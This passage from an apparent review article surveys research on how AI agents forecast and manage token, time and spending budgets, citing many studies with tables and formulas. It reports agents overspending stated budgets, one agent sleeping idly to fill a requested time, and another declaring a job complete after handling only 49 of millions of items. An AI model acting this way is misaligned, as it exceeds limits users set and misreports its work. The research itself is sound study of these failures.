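A smaller study of older models found errors in the same direction, except in some failed runs. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports forecasts 5 to 10 times off on six agentic tasks, such as building a web page or debugging a small project. GPT-5 finished all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, and its forecasts were between 5.9 and 26 times too long. GPT-4o finished two in about ten seconds, and its forecasts for those were also far too long. It failed the other four after about ten minutes each, and three of those forecasts were too low, the worst at 40% of the real time. Four failed runs are little evidence,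 but they fit the pattern in token use, where failure makes a job use more tokens than the agent expected.

Garikaparthi attributes the overestimates to what models can learn from text. Their training data contain many statements about how long tasks take people, but a model can't observe its own speed, which depends on hardware, network delays and how busy the provider is. A result from a separate set of 68 short tasks fits this explanation well. GPT-5 overestimated by a median factor of 7.8 when it reasoned as little as possible and 3.8 when it reasoned at length. More reasoning made the runs slower, bringing them closer to the long forecasts.

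Agents don't simply estimate the time a human would need, though. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that an earlier Fable model predicted a skilled professional would take about four times longer than it would, and Sol predicted about three times longer. The agents allowed for their own speed, but apparently not enough.

Agents have no similar body of human experience that could lead them to overestimate token use. People don't reread everything they have seen so far before each small step, and few texts record how many tokens that rereading uses. This may be why the same kind of system errs in opposite directions on the two resources, but nobody has tested this explanation.

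### Keeping to a requested time, and remembering it afterwards

A poor time forecast would matter less if an agent could fit its work to the time available. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents can do this by asking them to work on each task for a full stated period, with three different periods per task. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 5.1 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time.

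Astra therefore typically misses a requested time by a factor of only 1.18, while its forecasts of how long a task needs miss by a factor of 2.9. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish early and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Its score was higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only 23% of tasks. Astra was asked to fill a set period, and a limit that an agent must not exceed may affect its effort differently.

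The same study tested how accurately agents could estimate the time a finished job had taken. With the session still in view, their estimates were nearly right, and Sol's were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' errors rose to about 2.6. Much of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions, and without those questions all three agents were off by a factor of 2 or less.

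The agents apparently inferred the elapsed time from clues such as file dates and reported command durations. A harness that replaces old messages with a summary may also remove those clues. In Garikaparthi's test, GPT-4o had no such clues and estimated that its ten-minute runs had taken about 30 seconds or less.

### Jobs that an agent starts on other machines

In the earlier sales records example, most of the bill would come from the rented machine, so the agent would have to forecast how long a program would run on it. This cost is part of the external budget and has little to do with the agent's own thinking speed.

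In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill. They gave three models a description of a job on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI software, and asked how long it would take. The models made a single forecast and didn't work as agents. On 16 text-generation jobs, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 99% too low on average and GPT-OSS-120B's were 90% too low. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were 9% too high on average, and each was within a factor of two of the measured time.

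Percentages make large underestimates look smaller than they are, because a positive forecast is always less than 100% too low but can be any amount too high. A forecast that is 90% too low is off by a factor of ten, as is one that is 900% too high.

Whether a forecast is too high or too low therefore depends on the model as well as the resource. These were small jobs on one type of chip, and the two weaker models had little or no room to reason before answering. An agent that forecast a real data-processing job this badly would rent a machine for an hour and need it for ten. Even Opus 5.5 was unreliable on another kind of text-generation measurement, where only 22% of its forecasts were within a factor of two.

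### The planning fallacy and forecasts from past runs

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly overestimate how long their tasks will take. People tend to do the opposite, which Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross called the planning fallacy in a 1994 paper, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that the idea doesn't fit their results. Agents do underestimate how many tokens they will use, but the growing prompt would make those forecasts too low even if agents weren't optimistic about how smoothly the work would go.

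A common remedy for optimistic plans is reference-class forecasting, in which the planner bases the estimate on what similar jobs used in the past rather than on the details of the new one. Garikaparthi recommends something similar for agents, with developers logging how long each type of task takes and looking up the figure instead of asking the model.

Ouyang and colleagues compared six models' forecasts of their own token use with a simple baseline. For each new SWE-bench problem, the baseline forecast was the model's median token use on other problems. The models' own forecasts were better in all six cases, with average errors between 12% and 22% smaller, so an agent does learn something about how many tokens a job will take by looking at it first.

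The median was a very crude reference class because it gave every coding problem the same forecast. The researchers' statistical predictor learned from past runs and also used the wording of the task. Its forecasts before a run were more accurate than the agents' own for three of the six models and less accurate for the other three. Past runs don't seem to help much with forecasting a job whose course depends on what the agent finds along the way.

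Examples of earlier jobs help more when a job's settings largely determine its cost. Molakalapalli and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the measured times of five earlier jobs, and its average error on the 16 text-generation jobs fell from 19% to 8%. A standard statistical method that had learned from 32 earlier jobs did slightly better, at 5%. But on one group of jobs that trained models, Opus 5.5's average error rose from 27% to 39% with the examples. The two weaker models went from underestimating the text-generation jobs to overestimating them on average, and were still off by more than half.

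Agents also differ from human planners in what they remember. A builder remembers earlier houses, even if he ignores them when he plans the next one, but an agent that starts a fresh session has no record of its earlier runs unless someone supplies it. The harness should supply this record, because agents recall durations poorly without timestamps. The record also goes out of date when a developer switches models, because token use varies between them. On the same SWE-bench problems, Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5.

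Telling an agent about its past errors may not be enough to make its estimates accurate. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 that it had overestimated one task by 4.2 times and then gave it five new ones. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the new tasks differed from the old ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Some forecasts were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

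An estimate based on past runs has to include the failed ones, because an agent can't know in advance that its next job will succeed. The median may be a reasonable forecast, but about half of similar runs will need more. Someone who wants nine runs in ten to finish has to budget for the 90th percentile of past runs, which for token use can be several times the median.

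## Whether agents notice a shortfall while they work

When researchers ask an agent partway through a job what it will take to finish, it usually underestimates. On runs that are going to fail, it tends to keep predicting success until most of the budget is gone. Doing the work therefore doesn't reliably correct a low forecast. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that asked agents for a forecast, which may not happen in ordinary use. An experiment with broken search tools also suggests that agents can recognise trouble and carry on anyway.

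### Asking at every step

Lin and colleagues used finished runs to measure agents' estimates of the resources they still needed. They let an agent work through a task and recorded every step, the resources it used and the final outcome. They then showed the same model only the first step, with a tally of what it had used so far, and asked how much more the job would need. The model had to answer with a range, or with "impossible" if it thought the job could no longer finish within its limit. They repeated the question after each later step except the last, so a run of twelve steps gave eleven estimates. Because the run was already over, they knew how much more it had actually used after each point.

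The study used replay instead of live questioning because making estimates also uses tokens, which would have made it harder to measure how many the task itself used. The tally also meant that the model didn't have to track its own usage and only had to estimate how much more it would need to finish.

For a run that succeeded, a range from $L$ to $H$ earned the score

$$S = \mathbf{1}[L \le R \le H] \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{H-L}{R}\right)$$

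where $R$ is the true remaining cost. The first factor, coverage, is 1 if the range contains $R$ and 0 if it doesn't. The second, tightness, rewards narrow ranges. With 1,000 tokens truly remaining, a range of 800 to 1,200 contains the true figure and is 400 tokens wide, so it scores $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. A range of 300 to 700 is just as narrow but misses, so it scores 0. A range of 500 to 1,500 also scores 0, because it is as wide as the cost it is supposed to estimate. So does "impossible" on a run that succeeded.

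The test is hard. On average, an agent's most resource-intensive attempt at a coding problem uses about twice as much as its least intensive one, yet a model that gave a range from half to double its best guess would score zero, even if that range reflected its actual uncertainty. Some misses are also due to chance, because each estimate is scored against the one continuation that happened, and another from the same point might have used far more or less.

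### Five models on four kinds of task

The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all run with little or no reasoning before answering. Three of the four environments had token budgets: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, questions that take several searches to answer; and software repairs from SWE-bench. In the fourth, Warehouse, the agent managed a simulated electronics distributor's inventory for about five months, using demand data from a real company. Its budgets covered spending, time and storage space, so Warehouse was the only environment that tested estimates of an external budget.

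Lin and colleagues report that in all 20 pairings of a model with an environment, the estimates that missed were more often too low than too high, at every stage of the run. (In an appendix caption, they claim only that this held for most models.) Within an environment, the weaker models were more optimistic. The estimated ranges seldom contained the true value. Gemini's did so 50% of the time in Warehouse, the best result of any pairing, and Qwen's never did on Search-R1.

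Agents that were better at a task weren't always better at estimating the resources it would take. Opus answered 76% of the Search-R1 questions and Sonnet 71%, but Opus's estimated ranges contained the actual resource use only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet's. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 solved fewer problems than Gemini or either Claude model but gave the best ranges. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.35, but it attaches that figure to three different pairs of measures, so the individual comparisons are better evidence.

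Extrapolating from the rate of spending so far often predicted an agent's remaining spending about as well as the models did. For example, an agent that has spent $100,000 after two of eleven turns will spend another $450,000 if it continues at the same rate. The models usually beat this kind of extrapolation when they estimated storage space, especially early on. A harness could do the same calculation without querying the model, provided it knew how many turns the job would take. Warehouse fixes that number in advance, but most jobs don't.

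### Doubt that comes late or tells little

On runs that failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. If the agent cleaning sales records behaved like this under a two-hour limit, it would typically warn of a shortfall with less than 25 minutes left. It could still ask for more time, but it would be too late to choose a faster plan for the whole job.

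The verdicts changed as runs went on, but they did not always improve. Lin and colleagues scored them on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising feasible and impossible runs. Gemini's score on Sokoban was 40% for the first step and 62% over all steps. On the same comparison, Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell from 48% to 35%.

An "impossible" verdict can mean two things. The agent may be short of resources, or it may be unable to do the job at any price. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) deals with tasks that are infeasible because the agent lacks some necessary capability, and defines a false continue rate for them:

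$$\text{FCR} = P(\text{agent judges the task feasible} \mid \text{task is infeasible})$$

Renting another machine will not help an agent with a task it cannot do, but it might let the agent finish a job that is only short of time. Lin and colleagues counted a run as feasible only if it succeeded and stayed within its limit, so their "impossible" category includes both kinds of task. Their results show how well models predict failure, but not how often they recognise a shortfall specifically.

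An agent's doubt can also come earlier without being more useful. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models partial coding runs by another copy of the same model and asked how likely each run was to succeed.

| Average estimate of success | After 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
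| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

All three became less confident, and Opus ended up too pessimistic. But confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. An agent that quit when its confidence fell would have been about as likely to abandon a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

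Agents show the same weakness on longer research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of runs that could take up to 80 tool calls. They measured how often a successful run had a higher confidence rating than a failed one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 60% halfway through the runs, still below 70% when they were nine-tenths complete, and reached 85% only at the final step.

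Li and colleagues think that changes of direction explain much of this. On one set of web-research questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent later drops that line. Changes of direction probably make resource estimates unreliable in the same way, because the resources needed to finish an abandoned plan don't indicate how much its replacement will need.

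### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of having a harness end each run the first time the model output "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The four environments contributed very unequally to that result. The counts below are totals across all five models.

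| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs, by model | Failed runs stopped early | Wrong "impossible" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 41 of 251 | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 172 of 398 | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 44 of 125 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 293 of 320 | 545 |

Warehouse had the largest savings and nearly all the mistakes. Its failures were artificial because the simulation has no natural pass mark. The researchers took finished runs and assigned each a cash target and a set of budgets, chosen so that half the runs met them and half didn't. This is a reasonable way to test the verdicts, but it doesn't show how often a real business agent would fail. SWE-bench is closer to everyday work, and there the rule would have stopped about a third of the failed runs, with no wrong verdicts in the sample. Most Search-R1 runs were so short that they ended before any alarm.

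Each extra check is also another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded. If each of twenty checks let 98% of good runs through, independently of the others, only 67% would survive them all. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule that limits the loss of good runs across all the checks combined. After each of the first six steps, a simple classifier predicts whether the run will fail, using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) rather than asking the model.

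They tested the rule on recorded runs by three small models in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. When set to let 90% of successful runs finish, the rule would have saved between 25% and 60% of all tokens generated. A classifier given only the agent's visible behaviour did little better than chance after the first step, so signs of failure were present inside these models before they appeared in the agents' behaviour. The models might still not have been able to report those signs if asked. The method also requires access to a model's internals.

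### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues also tried to improve estimates through training, mainly with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simple Sokoban puzzles. Half of the test positions were impossible. Before fine-tuning, the model judged 25.5% of all positions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, and recognised only 5% of the impossible ones. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with correct answers, it judged about 90% correctly. They conclude that the model already had the ability and needed to learn the form of the answer.

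Ranges improved less. The untrained model's ranges contained the true token use 10.5% of the time. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, one version reached 47%, and the midpoints of its ranges were typically off by 28%. Another version reached 97% by learning to give ranges up to 2,000 tokens wide, but these were of little practical use because the whole job had a limit of 2,500 tokens. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning examples failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

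The skill transferred poorly between environments. Models trained in one environment and tested in another earned between 17% and 36% of the reward they had earned in the first. Even direct training on SWE-bench did little. The model judged feasibility correctly 29% of the time, and its estimated ranges never contained the true cost. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models already had this ability before training, at least outside small puzzles. The model trained on Sokoban may simply have learned to recognize hopeless positions.

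### Leaving the estimate to a separate forecaster

Ouyang and colleagues used a separate forecaster, TokenCast, instead of relying on the agent's own estimates. TokenCast is the statistical predictor that did about as well as the agents themselves before a run began. It can also make predictions during the run. At the start of each call to the model, it predicts what that call will use, and it revises the figure while the model is writing. After each call, it predicts what the rest of the job will take.

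They compared this remaining-cost estimate with the agent's own, with three methods adapted from tools that predict the length of a single response, and with a constant guess. The constant was the median remaining cost in past runs, whatever stage the current run had reached. These are the average errors on SWE-bench problems, in thousands of tokens:

| Agent's model | TokenCast | Agent's own estimate | Constant guess |
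|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 126 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 122 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 132 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 106 | 158 | 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 124 | 173 | 198 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 152 | 214 | 218 |

Partway through a run, the agents' estimates were only 2% to 13% better than a constant guess that ignored the run. Before starting work, the same agents had beaten a constant guess by 12% to 22%, so their advantage shrank even though they had more information. TokenCast beat the constant guess by 30% to 54%. The record of a half-finished run evidently helps predict how many more resources the run will use, but the agents' estimates reflected little of that information. The most useful signs for TokenCast were the length of the latest prompt, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent calls that had made no progress.

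Agents judged their own uncertainty better during a run than before it. Their 90% ranges contained the true remaining cost 77% of the time during a run, while the ranges they gave beforehand contained the true total cost 53% of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained the true cost 91% of the time, partly because they were wider.

Two of the recorded runs show why the end of a job is easy to misjudge. In one, GPT-5.4 was repairing a software library. TokenCast's forecast began at 195,000 tokens, rose to 282,000 when a compatibility problem blocked the agent's test, and fell to 252,000 once the agent had found a way round it. The run used 243,000. The agent used 38% of those tokens after its checks had passed, because it went on to review its changes and prepare files, rereading a long prompt at every step. In the other run, Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document in its first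 call but couldn't save the answer, because a file of that name already existed. Replacing the file and checking the result took five more calls at about 130,000 tokens each, so the job used six times as many tokens as it would have if the first save had worked.

Asking the agent is also costly. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs under seven token limits and ended a run whenever

$$S_k + \hat{R}_k > B$$

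where $S_k$ is the number of tokens used after $k$ calls, $\hat{R}_k$ the predicted remainder and $B$ the limit. With TokenCast's predictions, the rule used 21% fewer tokens on average than letting runs hit the limit, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. (Reaching the end doesn't mean that the agent solved the problem.) The saving was 35% at the tightest limit and 8% at the loosest. With the agent's own estimates, the rule used more tokens than it saved. The estimates took 166,000 tokens per run, more than the 134,000 that went on the work itself. TokenCast's predictions took about 33 milliseconds of computing time per run and no model tokens.

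A separate forecaster, however, has to learn from past runs. On kinds of task absent from its training data, TokenCast's errors in predicting remaining cost were 47% larger than the agent's own. After training on twenty tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller. *GainCtrl* (2026), which predicts whether further work on a repeated task will improve the result, also has to learn from complete past runs. On unfamiliar tasks, the agent's own estimate may therefore be the best available, even though it is poor.

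### What an agent can report and what it does

Lin and colleagues never gave their estimates back to the agent. TokenCast's forecasts never reached a working agent either, and Ouyang and colleagues leave that step to future work. Both studies applied their stopping rules to recorded runs, so they show what a model can report when asked, but not whether an agent would ask itself the question while working or act on the answer.

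*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared agents' reports with their actions, though it tested a failing tool rather than a shrinking budget. The agents answered questions using a search tool and could take eight actions. In some runs, the tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that the working agent never saw the question. The models called the broken tool's results useless at least 97% of the time.

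Most of the agents kept searching even after five useless results in a row. At that point, five of the seven answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it on 284 questions and answered one of them without being forced to. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The agents showed this awareness without being questioned. The openly available models often called the results useless in their own working notes, and those remarks mostly agreed with the answers on the copied conversations. The agents also didn't always expect more searching to help. Llama-3.1-8B estimated that answering at once was the better choice at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them. The original instructions didn't mention the limit on actions, which might have excused the extra searching. However, when the researchers stated the limit, the smaller models still mostly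 waited for the last permitted action. Most of these models are small or fairly old, and the most capable, Claude Sonnet 5, did partly act on its judgments without prompting.

In one variation, Zhang and colleagues supplied a second search tool, slower and more expensive, and suggested using it when the first wasn't useful. Switching to it was a modest, authorised way of reaching for another resource. Two of the agents switched at the first useless result. Another had switched on only 17% of the questions by its fourth action. None became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated. If agents treat shortfalls in the same way, one that acquires a second machine may be reacting to the first sign of difficulty, while others may recognise that they are running short and still acquire nothing.

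## What agents do when a stated budget runs short

An agent that can see its budget running out can carry on past the limit, economise by taking steps that use less of the budget to reach the same result, replan, stop with partial work, or ask for more. Researchers have seen agents do the first four. They know much less about whether agents ask for more, because their experiments usually give the agent nobody to ask.

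Telling an agent its limit changes how it works, often for the better, but doesn't reliably make it stay within that limit.

### Overspending with the prices in view

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within a spending limit when they know the price of every tool. In each of its 765 tasks, an agent answered a request by calling online tools. Each task had a budget of 50 and about twenty tools, with random prices between 5 and 50 per call, so the budget covered about two calls at the average price. In one condition, the agent had no information about prices or the budget. In another, the prompt listed the prices and kept a running total of the agent's spending.

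| | Runs over budget | Average spending | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no prices | 65.5% | 102 | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prices and running total | 32.8% | 43 | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 nano, no prices | 75.3% | 146 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, prices and running total | 12.4% | 38 | 48.5% |

Both models cut their spending by more than half once they knew the prices. GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in about a third of its tasks, mostly through repeated retries and unproductive exploration. Both are small models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

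The researchers also tried three existing methods that block any call the agent can't afford. One abandons lines of work that would exceed the budget, another gives each tool a quota of calls in advance, and the third adjusts the agent's plan as its balance falls. With these methods, GPT-4.1 mini never overspent and solved between 44.9% and 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% when it was only given the prices. A blocked agent keeps its money and can look for a cheaper tool.

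Their own method, INTENT, checks whether the agent can afford the rest of its plan as well as the next call. Before a call goes ahead, a separate model simulates the remaining run as if every tool gave the agent what it wanted, which produces a list of planned calls. For each planned call $k$, with price $c_k$, INTENT also predicts the chance $\rho_k$ that a single try will be enough. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs $1/\rho_k$ tries on average. INTENT therefore allows the next call only if the agent can pay for it and

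$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the money left and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the method is. Suppose an agent has 30 left and plans two calls at 10 each, with a 50% and an 80% chance of working. The list price is 20, but the expected cost with retries is $20 + 12.5 = 32.5$. If $\gamma$ is 1, INTENT blocks the first call and shows the agent the plan with its estimated chances, so that the agent can replan. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the figure falls to 29.25 and the call goes ahead.

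Agents tend to underestimate their remaining costs, while INTENT's formula tends to overestimate them because it ignores anything the agent learns from a failed try. With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano solved 76.0%, and neither overspent. Because of the simulations, both setups used about three times as many tokens as the agents that only had the prices in their prompts, so INTENT stays within the external budget partly by using more of the internal one.

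### Showing the agent its balance

A simpler remedy is to show the agent how much of its budget is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues built Budget Tracker, a small add-on that, after every tool response, reports how many tool calls the agent has used and how many remain (*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, 2025). They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 retail customer-service tasks. With a limit of ten tool calls per task, the tracker raised average success from 47.8% to 55.5% and reduced the average number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4.

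The gain was larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Under a limit of fifty calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of the problems without the tracker and 55.4% with it. It averaged about 46 calls either way. An average so close to the limit suggests that many runs reached it, and the tracker probably helped the agent submit a repair before the harness ended the run.

Showing an agent its remaining budget can also lead it to use more of that budget. On difficult web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches, but without the budget tracker it stopped after about 14 because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Raising the limit further didn't help. With the tracker, it made more searches as the limit rose, and its accuracy kept improving.

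The tracker included a short guide at the start that recommended how to use tools at different budget levels, and it showed each balance with a reminder to make the best use of the available resources. The results don't separate the effect of seeing the balance from the effect of this advice. They also don't show whether agents would be willing to overspend, because every run ended when its budget ran out.

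### Running out with nothing to deliver

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, and required an answer for every one. The agent had ten hours and five million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached tokens counting a tenth. That budget allowed roughly one or two tokens per item, so the agent couldn't read them all and had to write a program or train a small model to do the work.

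Ten models each attempted three such jobs twice. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. The agents had been told the harness would stop them, and they had a tool for checking how many tokens they had left.

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight failures. In one of them, a summary of its reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget. The agent then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples through separate calls to the model, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. The agent would have needed to estimate how much of the budget the script would use before launching it, or to put a limit inside the script. Showing the agent its balance after every step would not have helped much, because a single step can use the whole budget.

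Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 stopped runs. They still stated the budget, but the harness no longer ended a run when the agent exceeded it. Some results improved a lot. On a job that involved recognising AI-written text, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.500 to 0.800, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on a job that involved matching products to searches, Sol's score rose by only 0.074, to about half the score it gets by judging items one at a time.

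Of the 60 runs, 48 originally fell clearly short of the same model's item-by-item performance, and 47 still did after the reruns. Raising the token limit therefore fixed some failures but not most of the weak results. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because the researchers repeated only the runs that had hit the limit and started them afresh. A few of those would probably have gone better on a second try even under the old limit.

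In one of the other failures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened an input file, and the viewer cut off the display after 49 lines with a warning that there was more. The agent concluded that the whole job had 49 items, answered those and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens left. It had underestimated the work by a factor of tens of thousands, but it didn't run short of tokens because it never attempted the rest.

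### Training agents to respect a limit

Agents may ignore a stated budget because their training gave them no reason to stay within it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small models, with four and nine billion parameters, to work under limits that changed from run to run. Most of the tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps in which an agent runs errands by writing code. The researchers trained separate agents for limits on steps, tokens and calls to the apps. After every step, the agent saw its remaining budget. If it went over, it saw by how much and could keep going.

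Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. With 36 steps allowed, it completed 37% of the tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. Training that rewarded only task success improved these results, but the agent then used about the same number of tokens whatever its budget was.

The researchers compared ten rewards that took the budget into account. Let $R$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $c$ be the amount used divided by the budget. The simplest of these rewards, Gate, pays only for success within the budget:

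$$\text{Gate} = R \times \mathbf{1}[c \le 1]$$

Another, Dual, subtracts one penalty for going over at all and a further penalty that grows with the excess:

$$\text{Dual} = R - \Lambda_b\,\mathbf{1}[c > 1] - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\big(1, \max(0,\, c-1)\big)$$

Each budget $b$ has its own penalty $\Lambda_b$, with a maximum of 0.5. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds that budget in more than 5% of runs and falls otherwise.

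The table shows the score that five of the rewards give to a run that uses 150% of its budget. All five give 1 for a success within budget and 0 for a failure within budget. The last column shows the average gap in the rate of success within budget, in percentage points, between each reward and the best reward at the same limit.

| Reward | Success at 150% of budget | Failure at 150% of budget | Average gap to the best |
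|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Linear-Mag | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |
| Dual, at its highest penalty | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.9 |

Linear-Mag gives three quarters of the full reward for a success that uses 1.5 times the budget, so an agent trained with it has good reason to treat the limit as optional. It also had the largest gap. Most comparisons rest on a single training run, so the small differences between the leading rewards don't mean much.

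Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance, the share of runs that end within budget without a cutoff. It gives a higher reward for an honest failure within budget than for a success that goes over, so an agent that expects to overspend is better rewarded for stopping. Lamb and colleagues suspect that this made the agent hesitate near the limit and fail some tasks it could have completed. Lin and colleagues simulated early stopping with a rule in the harness, whereas this reward can teach the agent to stop by itself.

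Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also combined more app calls into each step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with ten steps available and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step, although its prompt gave the same advice to combine calls.

These skills carried over to budgets the agents had not seen in training and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. But no reward produced full compliance at every budget, and the researchers conclude that anyone with a strict limit still needs a cutoff.

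### A time limit that no run reached

A stated budget can change an agent's work long before the budget runs short. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OWE-Bench* on long engineering tasks with no pass mark, where the agent has to decide when its work is good enough. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task and tools each time and changed only the time limit in its instructions.

Opus scored 14.3 points higher on designing an electric aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges when the limit was eight hours instead of four. No run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 of 48 on the aircraft and 40 of 48 on the forecasts). With a four-hour limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. Raising the limit from eight hours to sixteen added another 10.8 points on the aircraft task.

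Opus apparently read the limit early and planned a job to fit it. If a user sets a cautious limit because the forecast was low, an agent like this may do a smaller job without running short. Nobody will then see an overrun or a request for more time, but the result may be worse than it could have been.

Other models responded differently. GLM-5.3 spent the same time on the aircraft and got the same score whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen. Across all 26 tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of every limit they were given, and the limits ranged from under 1% of the normal time to the full amount. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of its limits. In AgentTime, its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly extended its work to fill the requested durations, though many of those tasks had a natural end.

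Asking the user for more time isn't always worthwhile. On two of the tasks, Cole and colleagues gave one more hour to agents that had finished a full-length run. Scores rose by about half a point on average, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

### The price of asking

Asking before an overrun protects the user from an unwanted bill, but it also takes up the user's time and may leave the work waiting. Suppose there is a chance $p$ that the user would refuse the extra spending, and that spending it anyway would then cost the user $L$. If asking costs $W$, including the delay, it is worthwhile when

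$$pL > W$$

Suppose an agent processing sales records has used its budget of two machine-hours and needs three more, at two dollars an hour. There is a 30% chance that the user would rather take the partial table and save the six dollars, so the expected loss from continuing without asking is $0.3 \times 6 = 1.80$ dollars. If the agent asks, the user takes 20 minutes to answer, during which the idle machine costs 67 cents, and the user would pay 50 cents to avoid the interruption. Asking therefore costs 1.17 dollars, which is less than the expected loss, so the agent should ask.

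Now suppose the agent underestimates the remaining work and expects to need only one more hour. It calculates an expected loss of 60 cents, which is less than the 1.17 dollars it would cost to ask, so it carries on. If it makes the same estimate every hour, it can spend all six dollars without ever deciding to ask. Underestimating the remaining cost therefore makes an agent less likely to ask, as well as more likely to run short.

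The cost of asking also depends on timing. If the agent asks 20 minutes before its allotment runs out, it can keep working while it waits, so asking costs only the 50 cents for the interruption. If it notices the shortfall at the last moment, the delay adds to that cost.

The agent doesn't gain permission to overspend when the comparison makes asking look burdensome. If the user set two machine-hours as a firm limit, a third hour is unauthorised, whatever it costs, and the agent should ask or stop. The comparison is more useful to a user deciding in advance how much an agent may spend without asking.

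Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this trade-off for ordinary questions about what the user wants. Eight models handled customer-service tasks for simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers capped the number of optional questions, which they call an interruption budget, and scored the burden of each question. Every question cost one unit, with up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if the agent could have avoided it. They combined the results as

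$$U = R - \lambda A$$

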